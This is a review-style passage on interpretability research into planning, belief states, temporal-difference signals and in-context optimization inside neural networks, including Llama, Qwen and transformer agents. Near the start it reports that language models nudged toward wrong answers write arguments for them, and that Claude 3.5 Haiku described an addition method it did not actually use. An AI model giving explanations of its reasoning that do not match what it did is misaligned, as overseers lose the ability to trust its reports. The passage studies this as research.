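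The constant time a language model takes to produce each token, like the cap on a transformer's serial steps, limits only a single pass, and a model can write out a search over many passes. This weakens the argument, cited by Maar and colleagues, that a system that takes constant time per token can't be reasoning in a principled way. A written search relies on both the weights, which determine what to write next, and the text, which stores the intermediate results. It still counts as a learned procedure if training taught the model to use text this way, though the training text also contains many such procedures described by people.

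Researchers can read a plan that a language model writes out without using a probe, and they can test its role by editing it. If someone changes "0 + 5 = 5" to "0 + 5 = 0" and the model switches from right to left, the written step affected its choice. If the model still goes right, it may have recalculated the sum or decided on its answer before writing anything.

A model's written reasoning can hide an implicit plan. When researchers nudge a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an argument for that answer. Maar and colleagues point out that the model must already be considering the answer before it writes the argument, so the reasoning leads up to the answer much as a line of verse leads up to its rhyme.

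A model's description of its method can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. It described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But inside the network, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable. Researchers still need to check that a model used a written plan before treating the plan as the cause of an action.

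### Subgoals in networks that predict actions

Plans for physical tasks usually consist of stages, such as going to the door before crossing the room. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for such stages in networks that predict actions instead of words. They recorded agents visiting coloured locations in a set order, in a grid world and in a simulation of a four-legged robot. They then trained networks from scratch to predict the next action and observation in these recordings, which contained no rewards and no labels for where an agent was heading.

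In the grid world, linear probes could read the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations, and did so more accurately as the agent's movements revealed where it was going. To test whether these representations could guide behaviour, the researchers trained a small controller for each subgoal while keeping the network's weights fixed. A controller changes the activations e in a middle layer by adding a linear function of them, with U as a matrix of learned numbers:

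e ← e + Ue

When the controller for blue is switched on, the network produces all the movements needed to reach the blue location. The researchers got the network to complete longer tasks with new combinations of subgoals, at a high success rate, by switching on controllers in the right order. But they chose the order themselves, so this shows that the network can pursue a subgoal, not that it can plan a sequence of them.

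They next trained a "metacontroller", a separate network that generates controllers without being told the subgoals. At each step it proposes a new code z̃ for a controller and mixes it with the current code z:

z ← βz̃ + (1 − β)z

If β is near 0, the current controller stays, and if β is near 1, the new one replaces it. Although nothing in training explicitly required rare switches, β stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped towards 1 when the agent moved on to its next subgoal. During this training, the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including what the agent did later. The method depended on keeping the original network frozen. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again.

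Finally, they used these controllers to learn harder tasks, which gave a single reward only after the agent had visited every location in the right order. The original network, choosing one action at a time, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. Exploring by choosing subgoals succeeds far more often. With four stages and six possible subgoals at each, random choices get the whole order right once in 1,296 attempts on average, provided the agent reliably reaches each subgoal it chooses.

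In a method the researchers call "internal RL", a new policy reads the frozen network's activations and chooses controller codes to change them. A standard kind of outer training adjusts the new policy's weights from reward. The name makes the method easy to confuse with a learned reinforcement learning algorithm, but the researchers designed the procedure that updates the weights. With internal RL, the agents reached a high success rate, while the standard methods the researchers tested failed within a million episodes.

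The network learned to represent subgoals and to turn a subgoal into a long series of movements, without being designed to do either. But when Kobayashi and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the original network, it repeated familiar sequences and didn't explore new combinations of subgoals. The researchers' new policy had to learn how to combine the subgoals into plans.

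## Looking inside networks that learn by trial and error in their activations

A network with fixed weights can learn from reward, but it is rarely possible to tell how from its choices alone, because win-stay-lose-shift, value learning and Bayesian updating often lead to the same choices. Researchers have therefore compared the internal states of such networks with those of known algorithms, starting with recurrent networks trained on small tasks for which they could calculate the best possible policy.

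### A belief in the hidden state

In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) propose that an RL² agent's hidden state acts as a belief about which task the agent is in, and that the layer turning this state into actions is a policy over beliefs. To test this, they trained a second agent whose hidden state they reset after every episode, so it couldn't carry anything forward. From the second episode on, they told this agent which task it was in.

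The two agents behaved alike. In a bandit where one arm always paid 1 and the other never paid, both averaged 9.5 over ten pulls, the best possible average without knowing in advance which arm pays. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second. But these tasks are so simple that many algorithms would produce the same results. Win-stay, lose-shift also averages 9.5 in this bandit, since one pull reveals which arm pays. The experiment shows that the agent needs to remember only which task it is in, but it doesn't show how the hidden state represents that.

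Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, directly compared the internal states of trained recurrent networks with those of Bayes-optimal agents. They used ten tasks that involved predicting the next observation and four two-armed bandits, all with known optimal solutions. The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and training runs with different starting weights converged on the same behaviour.

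To compare the computations, they treated each agent as a machine with a state s, a rule g that updates the state after an input x, and a rule f that produces an output. Machine M simulates machine N if some map φ translates N's states into M's so that both rules still hold:

φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s))

f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s))

Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to act as φ and measured how far the translated states and outputs were from the correct ones. They did this in both directions, because two machines perform equivalent computations only if each can simulate the other.

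The optimal agents simulated the trained networks well, but the networks didn't always simulate the optimal agents. For example, an optimal predictor of a biased coin stores "two heads, one tail" after either heads, tails, heads or tails, heads, heads, while a network may end up in a different state for each order. Either state can be translated into the counts, but the counts can't be translated back into the right state because they don't record the order. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their networks retain such unnecessary details because training doesn't penalise them.

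In the bandit tasks, φ often mapped the states of untrained networks to the optimal agent's states about as well as it mapped those of trained networks. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after each history, so φ can learn to extract the counts even though the network has never used them. A match between states is therefore informative only if the outputs match too.

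Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, ran the same test on a wider range of tasks. Again, ordinary RL² agents, trained on reward alone, could play optimally without a compact belief. The researchers also built agents with a recurrent part trained only to predict observations and rewards, and a policy that received only a small summary of the recurrent state. The summaries matched optimal beliefs more closely in both directions. In a harder version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, only the agents with predictive training learned to use the informative arm well. On harder tasks, training on reward alone may thus fail to produce a usable belief at all.

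### Testing for posterior sampling

For the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), theory makes a more specific prediction: under Lee and colleagues' idealised conditions, it performs posterior sampling, acting on one task drawn at random from its belief. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether this holds for networks trained in practice. They call a network a posterior sampler if its action probabilities, given a record D, have the form

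π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here θ describes a possible task, p(θ | D) is the belief about it, and K is a fixed rule for how to act if θ is the true task. In Thompson sampling, K picks the best arm. The definition allows any prior belief and any K, so a network can differ from Thompson sampling and still meet it.

In an ordinary bandit, a posterior sampler's choices can depend only on how often it has pulled each arm and the total reward from each. Chen and colleagues tested for this by sorting the record from lowest to highest reward and, in a second test, by replacing an arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same average. Neither change should affect a posterior sampler's action probabilities.

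The other test is that a posterior sampler's action probabilities shouldn't change on average when it simulates its own future. Suppose a player faces the two-armed bandit with payout rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and believes with probability 0.9 that the left arm is the good one. A pull on the left arm wins with probability 0.82, which raises the belief to about 0.988, and loses with probability 0.18, which lowers it to 0.5. The average is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as the starting belief. If the average were different, the player would expect its belief to move in a known direction and should already have changed it. Mathematicians call this lack of change on average the martingale property.

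DPT predicts only actions, so it can't simulate future rewards. Chen and colleagues built two variants that can.

| Network | What it learns to predict | Same totals, altered record | Simulated futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | The best action | Failed every test | Not testable |
| DPT′ | The best action and its reward | Failed every test | Failed every test |
| GDPT | The next action and reward in a record | Failed every test | Failed all but two tests |

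Sensitivity to the order of the record wasn't the main cause of these failures. When the researchers redesigned DPT and DPT′ to ignore order, both still failed after the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed on simulated futures.

The results are strong evidence that the networks don't do exact posterior sampling, but little evidence of how far they depart from it. Each test used 5,000 bandits or simulated futures, enough to make even a tiny average discrepancy statistically significant. Sorted records are also unlike almost anything in training. GDPT earned nearly as much reward as Thompson sampling in one kind of bandit, so a network can perform nearly as well as a posterior sampler without sampling exactly from the posterior.

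DPT′'s failures on simulated futures are less informative, because even a perfect DPT′ could fail. Suppose the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.6, and the right arm is equally likely to have a reward probability of 0.9 or 0.1. A perfect DPT′ picks the right arm in half of its simulations. It then simulates that arm's reward as if the arm were the best one, so it generates a reward 90% of the time. The probability it assigns to the right arm being best rises from 0.5 to an average of 0.82 in these simulations and stays at 0.5 when it picks the left arm, for an overall average of 0.66. GDPT avoids this problem because it learns to predict whatever reward comes next, so its failures are more convincing.

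### Storing answers in memory

The failed tests rule out one algorithm but don't identify the one the network uses. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, got further by following the computation through a three-layer transformer. They trained it with the DPT method on two kinds of task modelled on rodent experiments. One was an open 5×5 grid with a hidden reward, and the other was a branching maze with 127 locations and a reward at the end of one branch. The network received each location as ten random numbers, which were new in every test task, so it couldn't recognise places from training.

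The transformer received a record of an exploratory walk, then its current location, and had to choose a move. In the grid, it was nearly perfect once the record contained a single visit to the reward. Standard value-learning algorithms did worse with the same records, partly because they can't learn from steps that lead away from the reward, whereas the transformer could infer the reverse move.

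Fang and Rajan tested whether the network was a value learner by training probes to read the value of its current location. In the branching maze, the probes worked only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too close to guide a longer journey. In the grid, they worked well everywhere, but the values they read matched straight-line distance better than they matched the available moves.

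The network still chose correctly when the researchers prevented the current-location token from attending to memories of the places along the route. A planner that works out a route when it has to move should need those memories. The researchers conclude that the network's strategy is neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning.

The explanation lies in how a transformer stores memories. Each remembered step is a token with its own activations, and every layer can add the results of new calculations to them. In the branching maze, the network appears to work as follows:

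1. The memory tokens exchange information, and the network marks those that lie on the route between the entrance and the reward.
2. The token for the current location finds memories that involve the same location.
3. If those memories are marked, the network reads the right turn from them. Otherwise it heads back towards the entrance.

Suppose the entrance E leads left to A and right to B, and A leads left to C and right to the reward at D. The network marks its memory of going from A to D because that step leads to the reward. It also marks its memory of going from E to A because that memory connects to the first one. At A, the network finds the marked memory of going to D and turns right. At B, it finds no marked memory, so it goes back to E.

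Several results support this account. In the last layer, the network needed only the memories that involved its current location, and it did worse when it could use only unmarked ones. Probes could decode the marks. They became accurate last for steps at intermediate distances from the reward, where the network has to connect the most steps.

In the grid, the network instead combines neighbouring steps into a map. By the second layer, probes could read each location's coordinates and the direction from there to the reward. The network then moves in roughly that direction, which explains how it finds shortcuts through places it has never visited.

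In both tasks, the memory holds partly finished answers as well as a record of events. The record appears earlier in the input than the current location, and information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so these answers can't depend on where the network is when it has to move. The network prepares for every possible starting point at once, then looks up the part it needs.

Whether this counts as planning depends partly on when planning has to happen. Fang and Rajan's tests rule out the network working out a route at the moment of choice, but marking a route backwards from the reward looks much like planning in advance. Bush and colleagues' definition also requires evaluation, which is missing here. A branching maze has only one direct route to the reward, and the open grid has no walls to avoid, so the network never has to compare a good route with a bad one. Mazes with loops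 and dead ends would be a better test. The researchers also trained the network on correct moves they supplied, so it isn't evidence of what training on reward alone would produce.

### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

The language model Llama 3 70B can improve at simple tasks when rewards appear in its prompt, although it was not trained specifically to solve bandits or mazes. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for temporal-difference errors in its activations in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*.

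Each of Llama's 80 blocks outputs a list h of 8,192 numbers for every token, and a single concept may be spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes h using features, only a few of which are active at once. An encoder f computes the feature activations z = max(0, f(h)), and a decoder g tries to rebuild h from them. Training minimises

‖h − g(z)‖² + β‖z‖₁²

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each block and task, then looked for features that rose and fell with the errors of a standard value-learning algorithm.

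In their first task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. The first choice never brought an immediate reward, so Llama had to connect it with the later reward. It often learned the best policy within 30 episodes, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance. A value-learning model that counted later rewards predicted Llama's choices better than one that counted only immediate rewards.

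In the second task, Llama read records of other agents learning to reach a goal in a 5×5 grid and predicted their next moves. It did better when the records showed the true rewards than when they showed random ones.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 places in three clusters and predicted the next place. Temporal-difference learning can also estimate how often a walker will visit each place in the future, an estimate called the successor representation. Llama's features correlated much more strongly with the errors from learning this estimate (0.60) than with the surprise of a learner that counts which place follows which (0.18).

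| Task | Correlation with the error | Effect of setting the features to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for reward | 0.58 | Llama earned less and behaved less like a value learner |
| Predicting other agents | At least 0.75 | Predictions became clearly worse |
| Predicting a random walk | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

The researchers zeroed one feature in the first and third tasks and four in the second. In the two tasks with rewards, zeroing features unrelated to the error did little harm. Setting the matching feature to a strongly negative value in the first task also made later features match the learner's values and errors less closely.

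### Does a matching feature prove the rule?

These experiments show that Llama uses information resembling temporal-difference errors. To run the update rule, it would also have to add a fraction of each error to a stored value and use the new value in its next choice. Finding a feature that matches the errors can't establish that Llama does this, because different algorithms compute similar errors.

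For example, Llama could count the wins and losses in its prompt before every choice, without ever updating a stored value. Suppose a bandit arm gives win, win, loss. Value learning with a starting estimate of 0.5 and α = 0.5 makes errors of 0.5, 0.25 and −0.875. Counting with the formula (wins + 1) / (plays + 2) gives errors of 0.5, 0.33 and −0.75. The two sets of errors have a correlation of more than 0.99, so a feature that represented the counting errors would look like a temporal-difference error, and zeroing it might harm performance.

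In the random walk, the comparison with simple counting makes some alternatives less likely, but the first task had no similar comparison with a record-keeping player. Each reported correlation is also the best of many, which makes a match look closer than it is. A more specific test would raise the error feature after one particular outcome. If Llama runs the update rule, its value for the action just taken should rise in proportion, and its other values should stay the same. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes weights that would make each transformer layer perform one such update, but no one has shown that Llama's weights work this way. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which circuits compute the errors or the values.

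No published study appears to have repeated the experiment in another language model. The closest later work concerns signals that resemble values. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found small sets of neurons from which probes could predict whether a model would solve a problem, and others that reflected how much each paragraph of reasoning changed its chances. Zeroing 1% of the neurons in one layer of a Qwen model, chosen using the probes that predicted success, cut its accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing random neurons made little difference. However, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen neurons may simply be ones with unusually large activations. The models also received no rewards to learn from while they worked.

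Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, studied something closer to learning from reward. They used 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs, receives +1 or −1, and eventually discovers a hidden rule such as "include a dash". They found a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that separates text written before the rule was satisfied from text written after. Pushing the activations in this direction on maths problems made the model less likely to change its approach, and pushing them the other way made it backtrack more. This is good evidence that an internal estimate of success influences behaviour. But another model had written the conversations in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how Qwen3-8B would update such an estimate from its own rewards.

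### Gradient descent without a change of weights

Some researchers have made a similar claim about learning from labelled examples instead of rewards. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one simplified attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on a linear model y = Wx. With N examples in the prompt and a step size η, the step is

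W ← W + (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)xᵢ

If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), W starts at 0 and η is 0.2, then W rises by 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1. The prediction for x = 3 moves from 0 to 3, halfway to the right answer of 6. When the researchers trained such a layer on many problems of this kind, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. This match is much stronger evidence than a correlated feature, because it identifies the whole calculation.

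von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the idea to transformers trained to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, but its objective is to fit a sequence, and it doesn't choose actions.

The result may not carry over to ordinary language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the hand-built solution would need some weight matrices in LLaMa-7B to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real ones are far less sparse. Gradient descent on a whole batch also gives the same answer regardless of the order of the examples, while LLaMa-7B's answers change with the order. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis for real language models.

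### Optimizers that designers build in

A network can also optimize internally because engineers put an optimizer there. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built language models whose layers solve a small fitting problem at every token. Each layer receives pairs of a key k and a value v, and finds the table of numbers Φ that best predicts the values from the keys:

Φ = argmin Σ ‖v − Φk‖² + a penalty on large Φ

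(The full version also gives older pairs less weight.) A standard algorithm called conjugate gradient solves the problem. It would run just as well in a network with random weights, so finding it in a trained MesaNet isn't evidence either way about whether training produces optimizers. Training determines which keys and values enter the problem and how the network uses the answer. MuZero's tree search is similar in this respect.

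MesaNet's performance does not settle whether ordinary networks learn to optimize internally. With up to a billion parameters, it predicted text better than earlier recurrent models did, so solving optimization problems is evidently useful for prediction, and training might therefore favour networks that learn to do it. The 2023 work on artificial sequences predicted, by the same reasoning, that if transformers already optimize internally, a layer that does so more efficiently should help them. But such a layer could help just as much if ordinary networks had never learned to optimize.
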